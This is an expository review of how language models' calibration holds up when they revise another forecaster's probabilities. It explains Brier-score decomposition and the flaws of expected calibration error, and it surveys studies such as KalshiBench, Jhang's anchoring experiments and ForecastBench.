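# Whether language models keep or lose calibration when they revise other systems' probabilities

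## What calibration is and when a revised probability keeps it

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. When a calibrated weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Judging whether 70% was the right number requires a record of many days with similar forecasts, because one wet day is not enough to tell.

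Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make forecasts, often starting from someone else's. A user may give the model the output of a statistical risk model, the average of a panel of forecasters, or a price from a prediction market, and ask for a better estimate. (A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability.) The original number is the upstream forecast, and the model's new number is the revision. Some upstream forecasts have a long record of good calibration, but whether the revision is also calibrated depends on a condition that has little to do with that record.

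### The condition for a calibrated revision

Let Y stand for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), P for the upstream forecast and Q for the revision. The revision is calibrated if, for every value q that the model states,

Pr(Y = 1 | Q = q) = q

or in words: among the events to which the model gives q, a share q happens. P appears nowhere in this condition. A perfectly calibrated market price therefore guarantees nothing about the revision, unless the model simply repeats the price.

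Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that a forecast is calibrated whenever it equals the true chance of the event given some body of information. The information may differ among the cases where the forecast is q, but the true chance given that information is q in each of them, so a share q of the events happens.

A language model that sees a market price and a news story stays calibrated if its probability matches how often events happen given that price and that kind of story. This is hard because the model has to judge how much of the news the price already reflects. If traders have lowered a candidate's price after a bad poll, and the model lowers the probability again because of the same poll, it counts the evidence twice. Mechanical rules can also lose calibration, since even the simple average of two calibrated forecasts is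 generally not calibrated.

Bröcker's result doesn't specify how much information the forecast uses, so a revised forecast can be calibrated and still use less information than the upstream forecast contained. If a calibrated source gives 0.8 to each of 100 events and 0.6 to each of another 100, a model that answers 0.7 to all 200 is also calibrated, since 140 of them happen, but its forecasts no longer separate the more likely events from the less likely ones.

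Stricter definitions of calibration exclude this case. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, judge each forecaster relative to the others' forecasts and show that this is stricter than ordinary calibration. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) defines "conversation calibration" for two agents who exchange predictions in rounds. It requires an agent's predictions to be calibrated for each value of the other agent's previous prediction. The model that answers 0.7 throughout fails this test because 80% of the events happened when the source gave 0.8. Testing the stricter property takes much more data, because the frequency of events must be estimated separately for each pair of upstream forecast and revision.

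A source's calibration on one kind of question is weak evidence of its calibration on another. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, on 18 text-labelling tasks. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.063 on a task about Indian English dialect and 0.538 on a task about empathy in peer-support conversations. A market's general reputation for calibration therefore does not show that the particular prices in a study were calibrated.

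### The Brier score and its three parts

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If an event has a true chance c and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

(q − c)² + c(1 − c)

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first term is zero only when q = c. Forecasters therefore cannot improve their score on average by stating a probability they don't believe. Statisticians call such a score "proper".

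The Brier score mixes calibration with something else, and forecasters have long known how to separate the two. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, retraces the steps: Sanders in 1963 grouped events by the probability they had received and split the score in two, and the law of total variance then divides one of the halves again. The result, usually credited to Murphy (1973), is

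Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Among events given the same forecast q, c is the share that happened. The base rate, b, is the share of all events that happened. Calibration error is the average of (q − c)². Resolution is the average of (c − b)², which is large when c varies widely between forecasts. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the questions.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models, mostly from 2025, 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without the market prices. On events that resolved from mid-2025 on, Claude Opus had a calibration error of 0.012, resolution of 0.034 and uncertainty of 0.215, which give a Brier score of 0.193. On events from before 2025, many of which the model could have met in its training data, the score was 0.207. A 0.018 drop in uncertainty accounts for more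 than the whole 0.014 improvement on the newer events. Calibration was better on those events but resolution was worse, and the model's margin over a constant base-rate forecast shrank slightly. Because Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, a revised forecast should be compared with its upstream forecast on the same events.

### One forecast and four ways to revise it

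Suppose a calibrated source gives a probability of 0.80 to each of 100 events, and 80 of them happen. Repeating 0.80 for each event gives a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

A model with no information of its own might treat 0.80 as too extreme and lower every forecast to 0.65. The events still happen 80% of the time, so each forecast is now 0.15 below the actual frequency, and the Brier score rises by 0.15², from 0.16 to 0.1825.

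Another model moves each forecast up or down by 0.1 at random. The average stays at 0.80, so checking only the average would not reveal the error. But 80% of the events happen whether the forecast is 0.90 or 0.70, so both groups are miscalibrated, and the score is 0.17.

Now suppose half of the 100 events each have a true chance of 0.95 and the other half 0.65. The source was calibrated over all 100 but could not tell the two halves apart. A model that can tell them apart, and states 0.95 for the first half and 0.65 for the second, is calibrated and scores 0.1375.

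Finally, a model separates the same two halves but overstates the difference, giving 0.99 for the first and 0.50 for the second. Its probabilities are no longer calibrated in either half, but its Brier score of about 0.150 is still better than the source's.

| Revision of 0.80 | Average gap | Calibration error (squared) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 |
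| Lower all to 0.65 | 0.150 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.1825 |
| Random 0.90 or 0.70 | 0.100 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.1700 |
| 0.95 and 0.65, correct split | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 |
| 0.99 and 0.50, correct split | 0.095 | 0.0121 | 0.0225 | 0.1495 |

A simple rule connects the columns. Source and revision face the same events, so uncertainty is the same for both and drops out when one subtracts their Brier scores. A calibrated source has no calibration error. What remains is

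gain in Brier score = resolution gained − calibration error introduced

with the calibration error in squared form. For the overstated split, the resolution gained is 0.15² = 0.0225. The calibration error is the average of 0.04² and 0.15², or 0.01205. The difference is 0.01045, which is also the distance from 0.16 to the unrounded score of 0.14955. All of this gain comes from the likelier half. In the other half the model went from 0.80 to 0.50 when the truth was 0.65, and so ended up as far off on one side as the source had been on the other.

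*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a design for a forecasting benchmark, derives the general form of the rule, which does not require a calibrated baseline. In this form, the gain also includes the baseline's calibration error. If the source had given 0.65 for events that happen 80% of the time, a model could have gained 0.0225 by raising every forecast to 0.80, without being able to tell any event from another. An improvement over an uncalibrated source may be only this kind of correction, and it does not show what the model would do to a calibrated source.

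If a source is already calibrated, a model can improve on its probabilities only by adding information that they lack. Bröcker shows that a forecast computed from another forecast alone, with or without added randomness, cannot have more resolution than the original, and that if the original is calibrated, no such forecast has a better expected score. So if prices are calibrated, shading all of them towards 50%, for example, can only do harm.

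Random noise adds its own variance (here 0.1² = 0.01) to the Brier score whatever the original forecast, but the increase is not always all calibration error. It was in the example because the source gave only one value and so had no resolution to lose. When upstream forecasts spread over the whole range, noise also mixes likely events with unlikely ones, so part of the increase comes from lost resolution. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran a simulation in which one artificial agent followed the market price with added noise. Its calibration error was close to the market's (0.006 against 0.008), but its resolution was lower (0.048 against 0.058) and its Brier score was worse. The simulation is not evidence about any real model, but it shows how a careless revision can pass a calibration test.

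### Expected calibration error and its weaknesses

Most studies of language models report calibration as expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the analyst sorts forecasts into bins, finds the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. The second column of the table is the ECE when each distinct forecast has its own bin.

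ECE uses absolute gaps, while Murphy's calibration error uses squared ones. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) treats the two as the same quantity in a footnote. For the overstated split they are 0.095 and 0.012, and only the squared figure fits the accounting rule. ECE also reveals little about whether a revision helped. In the table, random noise and the overstated split have almost the same ECE, but the noise made the Brier score worse by 0.01 and the overstated split improved it by about as much.

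The choice of bins can also distort ECE. Errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin, so a bin wide enough to hold both 0.70 and 0.90 would give the noisy revision an ECE of zero. Narrow bins avoid this but hold few events, so chance alone produces gaps. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and measured its ECE on samples of 200 with 15 equal-width bins, the most common choice. The measured error was systematically well above zero. They found that this bias was most severe for perfectly calibrated models and smaller when each bin held the same number of cases.

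This bias is a problem when the question is whether a calibrated source stays calibrated. If 100 events with chances near 0.8 are split into ten bins of ten, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will show an ECE of roughly 0.10 by chance, which is as large as the true calibration error caused by the random noise in the example. An ECE for the revision therefore means little without the ECE of the unrevised upstream forecast on the same events and bins.

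With finer bins, tiny changes in the forecasts can greatly change measured calibration. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) and *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) give the example of a forecaster who assigns 1/2 to two events, one that always happens and one that never does. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If the forecaster moves them to just above and just below 1/2, the exact ECE jumps from 0 to almost 1/2. The Brier score hardly changes, because the increase in resolution offsets the increase in calibration error. A language model that revises some 50% forecasts to 49% and others to 51% can have a similar but smaller effect. The accounting rule still gives the right total, but the split between calibration and resolution depends on which forecasts the analyst groups together.

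*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins. It uses the fact that squared calibration error equals the improvement in Brier score from the best possible relabelling of the forecasts. For the overstated split, the relabelling changes 0.99 to 0.95 and 0.50 to 0.65, which improves the Brier score by 0.012. The analyst fits the relabelling on one part of the data and measures the improvement on another, so the estimate tends to be too low, whereas binned ECE tends to be too high.

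ECE also depends on accuracy when the probability is a model's confidence in its own answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the example of two models that always state 90% confidence. If one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30, although they express confidence in the same way. Over 40 comparisons between pairs of real models, the greater a model's advantage in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's (a correlation of −0.67), and the ranking of two models often reversed once accuracy was held equal. The less accurate model is worse calibrated by definition, but that does not show that it handles uncertainty worse. The problem mostly goes away for revised forecasts of outside events, because the source and the model are scored on the same events and neither affects how many happen.

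### The base rate, the copier and a fair test

A forecaster who gives every event the base rate is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about any particular event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one becomes pope. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five front-runners wins, a rate of 20% rather than 10%, so this observer looks miscalibrated despite having the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better). With a single election, though, the 20% is mostly an accident of small numbers, and the observer might prove well calibrated over many elections.

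The same conflict appears in measurements on language models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared ways of reading confidence from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 factual and mathematical questions. The confidence the models stated in words had the lowest ECE, 0.037, but the worst Brier score, 0.171. It stayed close to the base rate and separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Agreement among ten sampled answers had a higher ECE, 0.070, but twice the resolution and a better Brier score, 0.147.

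Beating the base rate is too easy a test for a revision. In the study by Li and colleagues, four Claude models beat it by 0.024 to 0.033 on the newer events without seeing any price, and a model that sees a good price can beat it by repeating that price. A revision should instead be compared with the copier baseline, the score that the upstream forecast earns unchanged. Paleka and colleagues recommend something close to this for forecasting benchmarks in general. Since a model may find the market's forecast anyway, they suggest openly giving it the past market data and measuring its edge over the crowd.

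An evaluation has to report the copier baseline with both kinds of measure. On the Brier score alone, the overstated split counts as a success, and someone who relies on its 0.50 does not learn that such events happen 65% of the time. On ECE alone, a model that replaced every market price with the base rate would pass. Neither measure is sensitive to rare events. A model that changes a correct 1% to 2% doubles the stated risk but adds only 0.0001 to the Brier score and 0.01 to ECE. Paleka and colleagues advise also reporting the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

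A fair test also needs many events. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true edge of 0.02 in Brier score over the market, and about 1,400 for an edge of 0.01. This assumes that events are evenly balanced and that the forecaster departs from the market price by 0.15 on average. Larger departures make the comparison noisier. By the same method, the overstated split, with a gain of just over 0.01 and departures of 0.19 and 0.30, would need roughly 2,500 events.

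## The probabilities language models state, alone and after seeing another number

A model's revised probability depends on the probability it would give without an upstream forecast and on how far the forecast shifts that probability. Researchers have mostly studied these separately. Some ask models for verbalised confidence, a probability written out as text, and compare it with what happened. Others show models a number or a piece of evidence and measure how far the answer shifts, usually without checking the answer against what happened.

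### Early findings on stated confidence

The first studies used quiz questions, so the probability was the model's confidence in its own answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) summarises two of them. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that most stated confidences lay between 80% and 100%, usually at multiples of five, and that calibration error fell when the models gave several guesses with a probability for each. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers instead of one lowered expected calibration error on two sets of questions but raised it on a third.

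Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may explain part of the overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that grading answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing more than admitting uncertainty. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, suggests that human raters may also prefer answers that sound confident, but does not test this.

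Quiz results are a weak guide to forecasting because a model may remember the answers. Later studies therefore used events that happened after the models' training data ended.

### Forecasts made without a market price

Nel's benchmark, KalshiBench, has 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. All closed in October or November 2025, after the training cutoff (the date the training data end) of every model tested. Five models received each question and its resolution rules, but no price. Each model had to answer yes or no and give the chance of "yes" on a scale from 0 to 100, and the prompt included an instruction to be calibrated.

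ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. The overconfidence is real, but the scoring probably exaggerates it for four of the models. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. It was evidently stating confidence in its own answer, but the scoring treated the number as the probability of "yes", so a "no" with 95% confidence counted as a 95% forecast that the event would happen. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen show the same mismatch to a lesser degree.

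| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Reported ECE | Average confidence | Correct answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

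The last column avoids the problem because average confidence treats 10 and 90 alike, as 90% confidence in one side, and so is the same under either reading. By this measure all five models are overconfident, by 4.5 to 16 points, and GPT-5.2 is no longer the worst. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

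Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instruction, so its ECE is easier to interpret. Its forecasts were too extreme at both ends. It gave 36 events less than a 10% chance, and 7 of them happened (19%). It gave 20 events more than a 90% chance, and 14 of them happened (70%). On a sample of this size, chance alone would produce an ECE of roughly 0.06. Claude's Brier score was 0.227, slightly better than the 0.240 that always forecasting the base rate would give.

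Li and colleagues measured a calibration error of similar size for Claude Opus on Polymarket questions. Their squared figure of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.11. They also found that the four Claude models tended to err on the same events. On newer events, the squared errors of two Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome raises every forecaster's error, but the finding suggests that averaging several Claude models would remove little of the error.

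Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, compared 15 models with the prices on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The models received 208 questions without prices. Closing prices reflect news up to the last minute, which would make the comparison unfair, so Douven used the price on each model's training cutoff date. Every model still did worse than the market, with Brier scores 1.6 to 2.6 times as high.

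The fairest of these comparisons involve three GPT models with a cutoff of September 2024, when 181 of the 208 questions were still open. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 0.328, GPT-5.2 scored 0.338 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.347, while the market scored 0.204. About three quarters of the questions had closed by August 2025, the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. For these two models, the market prices "at the cutoff" are therefore mostly closing prices, and the training data may have included many of the outcomes.

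Douven reports no measure of calibration for the models or the market, but the three-part formula for the Brier score gives a minimum for the models' calibration error. About half of the events happened, so the uncertainty term was 0.25. Resolution cannot be negative, so calibration error must be at least the amount by which a score exceeds 0.25. For GPT-5.4 Mini, that amount was 0.078 in squared terms, which means a typical gap of at least 0.28 between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The market's average closing price was 0.53 and 51% of the events happened, but comparing two averages is a very weak test of calibration.

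The accuracy of a model's own forecasts depends heavily on the questions. Li and colleagues and Douven both tested Claude Opus 4.6. On recent Polymarket questions, it beat the base rate by 0.024. On Manifold questions, it scored 0.284, which is 0.034 worse than answering 50% every time, even though most of those questions had closed before its training cutoff. The prompts also differed, so the questions may not explain the whole difference.

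Averaging the 15 models helped slightly on the 208 questions, scoring 0.266 against 0.273 for the best single model. Douven obtained a larger improvement by fitting the combination to past results. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the simple average scored 0.313. A logistic regression that learned a weight for each model from older questions scored 0.241, and a formula that used only the difference between two models' forecasts scored 0.243. Most of this improvement can be explained by avoiding extreme forecasts, though Douven attributes it to models whose errors complement each other. The two-model formula can only produce probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which achieves 0.063 of the formula's 0.070 improvement over the simple average.

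The newest models in these forecasting tests date from early 2026. The experiments on how models change their probabilities after seeing another number include newer models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### How far models move towards a number

Psychologists call it anchoring when people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Experiments on language models have given mixed results on how strong the effect is, according to the review in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026). Huang and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models and found less anchoring in larger models and in those that reason before answering. Takenami and colleagues (2025) also found less anchoring in reasoning models, in simulated price negotiations. But Lou and Sun (2026) found that stronger GPT models still anchored,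 even when told to ignore the number.

Anchoring on an irrelevant number is an error, but a model revising a good forecast should stay close to it. In autumn 2026, Jhang tested whether how strongly a number influences a model's answer depends on where the number comes from. For each of 50 factual quantities, the model saw the true value either multiplied or divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt described this number as the output of an unrelated random generator and asked whether the truth was higher or lower. Another attributed the same number to a reliable reference source.

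Jhang measured the pull with an index:

index = [ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

An index of 0 means the numbers shown to the model had no effect, and 1 means its two estimates were as far apart as those numbers, as they would be if the model copied them. If the true value is 100, the model sees 150 in one conversation and 67 in another. With an index of 0.43, its estimates might be about 119 and 84.

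| Model | Index for a "random" number | Change when the source is "reliable" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.16 to 0.09) | +0.46 (0.29 to 0.66) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | +0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.18) | +0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.12) |
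| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.94 to 0.98) | −0.04 (−1.29 to 1.10) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.23 to 2.23) | −1.32 (−2.83 to 0.06) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely moved towards the random number but moved nearly halfway towards the reliable one. Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly moved towards either when it reasoned at length. The intervals for the last two models are too wide to support a conclusion. Most of these results are descriptive because Jhang's preliminary tests had ruled out formal tests for several models.

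One reason was that the models could already answer many of the questions. In the preliminary tests, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the true value without help 80% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 70% of the time. A model that can already give the correct answer should ignore any other number, so a low index need not show resistance to anchoring. GPT-6.1 Sol's high average of 0.43 is more surprising. If it could also answer about 80% of the 50 main items without help, copying on the remaining fifth could not produce that average, so it must sometimes have replaced a correct answer with a wrong number that had a good label.

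In another of Jhang's experiments, six model configurations (each a model with particular settings) estimated the probability that one of two options was better for a person, in 32 everyday choices. Telling the model that a random process had made one option the current state or the default shifted the average answer by less than 2 points. Advice from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances shifted it by more than 5 points in every configuration. The choices had no correct answers to check the probabilities against.

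In both experiments, models could read in the prompt whether the source was trustworthy. They seem to do worse when they have to judge trustworthiness themselves. According to Jhang's review for the hearsay paper, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2026) found that models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. Schuster and colleagues (2026) found that models preferred institutions to individuals and social media, but the preference reversed when a less credible source repeated its claim several times.

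### How far models move after new evidence

Revising a forecast also means weighing a starting probability against new evidence. Some questions supply every number needed to do this. For example, suppose that 10% of people have a condition, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive then has a 50% chance of having the condition. In Jhang's preliminary tests, all six configurations came within one point of the right answer on all 48 problems of this type.

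The arithmetic became harder when Jhang put the numbers into a story. Four models that answered without first reasoning were off by 11 to 26 points on average, while gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers, was off by less than 0.1. Some answers looked copied from the story. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, Qwen3-8B repeated one of the story's percentages in 14 of 32 answers. In a later test with four models, asking them to write out the arithmetic reduced the average error from 5.1 points to 0.8.

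News stories rarely state how strong the evidence is, so a forecaster has to judge it. Jhang's hearsay study, from October 2026, measured how far a single sentence moves a stated probability. Each item had a short description of a scene, a statement about it, one sentence that made the statement more likely and another that made it less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water festival nearby weakens that conclusion. The models gave their probabilities without and with the added sentence in separate conversations. Jhang tested 15 configurations, two of them on 240 items and the rest on 120.

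On average, the new sentence moved the probability 16.1 to 28.9 points in the expected direction. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average was 25.3 points, and the probability moved in the expected direction in 83% of cases and in the opposite direction in 9%. For OLMo-2, a much smaller model, the probability moved in the expected direction in only 55% of cases and did not change in 29%.

Jhang then presented the same sentences as hearsay, beginning with "Someone said that". The probabilities moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of the 15 configurations, with no clear effect in the other two. GPT-6.1 Sol's moved 5.4 points less, a reduction of about a fifth. Moves in the wrong direction also became more common, rising from 9.2% to 11.7%, so the new wording did more than weaken the evidence. It is unknown whether a fifth is the right discount for an anonymous remark, because the annotators who labelled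 the sentences recorded only which way each should move the probability, and the scenes had no outcomes to score.

Jhang also found a drawback to one remedy for extreme answers. Among the first three models tested, 25% to 42% of direct answers were at most 5% or at least 95%. A model that starts at 95% has little room to move up. Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them reduced the share of extreme answers to between 4% and 14%. But it also reduced the movement after new evidence, from 25.3 to 22.8 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 20.0 to 6.3 for OLMo-2. Less extreme probabilities may be better calibrated, but a model that barely responds to evidence loses resolution.

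Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, come closer to real forecasting. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs, each matching a question from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, with news that appeared later. Every question had at least 100 individual forecasts. A model gives one probability as of the question's date, then reads a short extract from the news and gives another as of the news date. Yuan and colleagues compare the change in the model's probability with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast, but do not score either forecast against the outcome.

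The six open models tested had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Their stated probabilities matched the direction of the crowd's change (up, down or none) in only 22% to 35% of cases. When prompted only for the direction, the best model reached 49%.

Yuan and colleagues' main results do not establish their conclusion that the models move far too little. The paper reports the squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's, which corresponds to a typical discrepancy of 0.15 to 0.16. A model that moved too far could produce the same figure. Two features of the design also add to the discrepancy. The models answered on a ten-step scale, so they could not make small changes, and a formula rescaled the crowd's forecasts, leaving 50% at 0.50 but turning 100% into 0.73.

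When given all the news since the question opened instead of only the latest item, the models agreed with the crowd less often on the direction of change. Agreement fell from 35% to 32% for the reasoning model with 7 billion parameters and from 34% to 30% for the one with 8 billion. Both also changed their probabilities more often when the crowd had not changed its own. The models may have treated overlapping stories as separate evidence, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

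Yuan and colleagues also added the crowd's forecast to the prompt as an upstream forecast, but found no measurable improvement. They were scoring the distance from that same crowd, so even copying the number should have helped. These small models therefore probably made little use of it. The result may not hold for larger models.

The crowd's own calibration is also less certain than Yuan and colleagues suggest. They support it by noting that about half of the observed frequencies on Metaculus fell within the 90% interval around perfect calibration. If the crowd were perfectly calibrated, about nine in ten should. The crowd may still be much better calibrated than the models, but a model that agrees with the crowd is not necessarily well calibrated.

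### What to expect when the number is a forecast

The anchoring results suggest that some current models will move partway towards a market price if the prompt presents it as reliable. The effect on calibration depends on the model's own forecast. Suppose a calibrated market gives 0.60 to each of 100 events, and a model with no information beyond what the traders have would forecast 0.90 for each on its own. If the model copies the price, its forecasts are calibrated. If it moves halfway, to 0.75, its forecasts are 0.15 too high, and its Brier score is 0.0225 higher than if it had copied the price. If it stays at 0.90, its score is 0.09 higher.

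Two models can move equally far on average but add different amounts to the Brier score. A model that copies the price for 50 of the events and ignores it for the other 50 moves as far on average as one that always moves halfway to the price, but it adds 0.045 to the Brier score, twice as much. Jhang's averages cannot distinguish between these two patterns. They also concern factual quantities, and models may treat probabilities differently.

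The direction of the error is also hard to predict. The overconfidence that Nel found would push moderate prices towards 0% or 100%, whereas underconfidence would pull extreme prices towards 50%. A model may also adjust too much for a headline and double-count evidence already in the price, or adjust too little and miss news that broke after the last trade.

A source's label could influence models more than its actual record. In Jhang's experiment, every number labelled "reliable" was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 still moved almost halfway towards these numbers. Models could also move towards a badly calibrated panel's probabilities if the prompt describes the panel as expert. No experiment here gave models a source's track record and tested whether they trusted an accurate source more than an inaccurate one.

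A study of calibration after revision needs an upstream forecast of known calibration, the model's revision of it, and the outcome, all for the same events. The studies by Nel, by Li and colleagues, and by Douven had outcomes but did not show the models a forecast. Jhang's two studies showed models numbers and evidence, but the questions had no events to score. Yuan and colleagues showed models a forecast of real events but scored the answers by their distance from the crowd's forecast, so a model that improved on the crowd would score worse than one that copied it.

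## Models shown the market's forecast in ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a benchmark that began in 2024, has most of the features needed to study revision. Its questions concern real events, many models receive a crowd's forecast before giving their own, and the organisers have run some models both with and without that forecast. But the organisers publish accuracy scores and no measure of calibration.

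### Market questions, freeze values and leaderboards

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, releases new questions every two weeks. Half are "market questions" from four public platforms: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One from September 2025 was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as stock prices. These have no crowd forecast, so only the market questions are relevant here.

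*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design. On the day the organisers create a question set, they record the crowd's current forecast for each market question as the "freeze value". Forecasts are due ten days later, which leaves time to survey human forecasters, so a model given the freeze value is working with a crowd forecast that is ten days old. One question was whether Cavendish bananas would fall below half of world banana exports before 2035. Its freeze value was 0.48, explained as "the community prediction". In the published prompts, the model is asked for a probability but isn't told how much weight to give the freeze value.

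*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) introduced separate baseline and tournament leaderboards. Models on the baseline leaderboard have no tools and do not see the freeze value. Entrants on the tournament leaderboard see the freeze value and may use any tools, extra training or combination of models.

### The first comparison with and without the crowd's forecast

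Karger and colleagues tested 17 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table gives Brier scores for six of them when prompted to list arguments for and against before answering. The larger set has 897 forecasts on market questions, and the smaller has 76 on questions that human forecasters also answered.

| Model | 897 forecasts, without freeze value | 897 forecasts, with freeze value | 76 forecasts, without freeze value | 76 forecasts, with freeze value |
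|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.114 | 0.069 | 0.125 | 0.113 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.120 | 0.078 | 0.133 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.115 | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.123 |
| GPT-4 | 0.121 | 0.100 | 0.137 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.141 | 0.112 | 0.149 | 0.129 |

The freeze value improved every score on the larger set and all but one on the smaller set. The models still did worse than the crowd, whose forecast on the due date scored 0.048 on the larger set and 0.073 on the smaller one. That forecast was ten days newer than the one in the prompts, but according to a later estimate, those ten days gave an advantage of only about 0.008.

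These scores exaggerate the benefit of copying. Karger and colleagues published before many questions had resolved, and scored forecasts on those questions by their distance from the crowd's latest forecast. A model that repeated the crowd's number would score well on such a question whether or not the crowd was right. The larger set also includes questions about pairs of events, such as whether both will happen. For these, a model had to combine two crowd forecasts instead of copying one.

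Adding news articles to the freeze value did not reliably improve scores. On the larger set, all five models with published results got worse, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which went from 0.078 to 0.101. On the smaller set, two of the five improved and three got worse. The models may have counted news that the price already reflected, but the scoring of unresolved questions could also explain this pattern, because it penalises any move away from the crowd.

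### GPT-4.5 and the copying shortcut

By October 2025, several newer models had joined the benchmark, but GPT-4.5 had the best score on market questions. Bastani and colleagues found that it was mostly repeating the freeze values. Its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994, matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and differed from them by a median of half a percentage point.

The small differences are better evidence of copying than the correlation is. If a model moved every price a third of the way towards 50%, its forecasts would have a correlation of exactly 1 with the prices, even though it had changed most of them substantially.

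A model that copies the crowd's forecast keeps the crowd's calibration, because it gives 70% to the same events the crowd did. Resolution is also unchanged, so the model adds nothing. A good calibration result for GPT-4.5 on these questions would mostly reflect the forecasting platforms' calibration, and would not show that the model can judge when a price is wrong.

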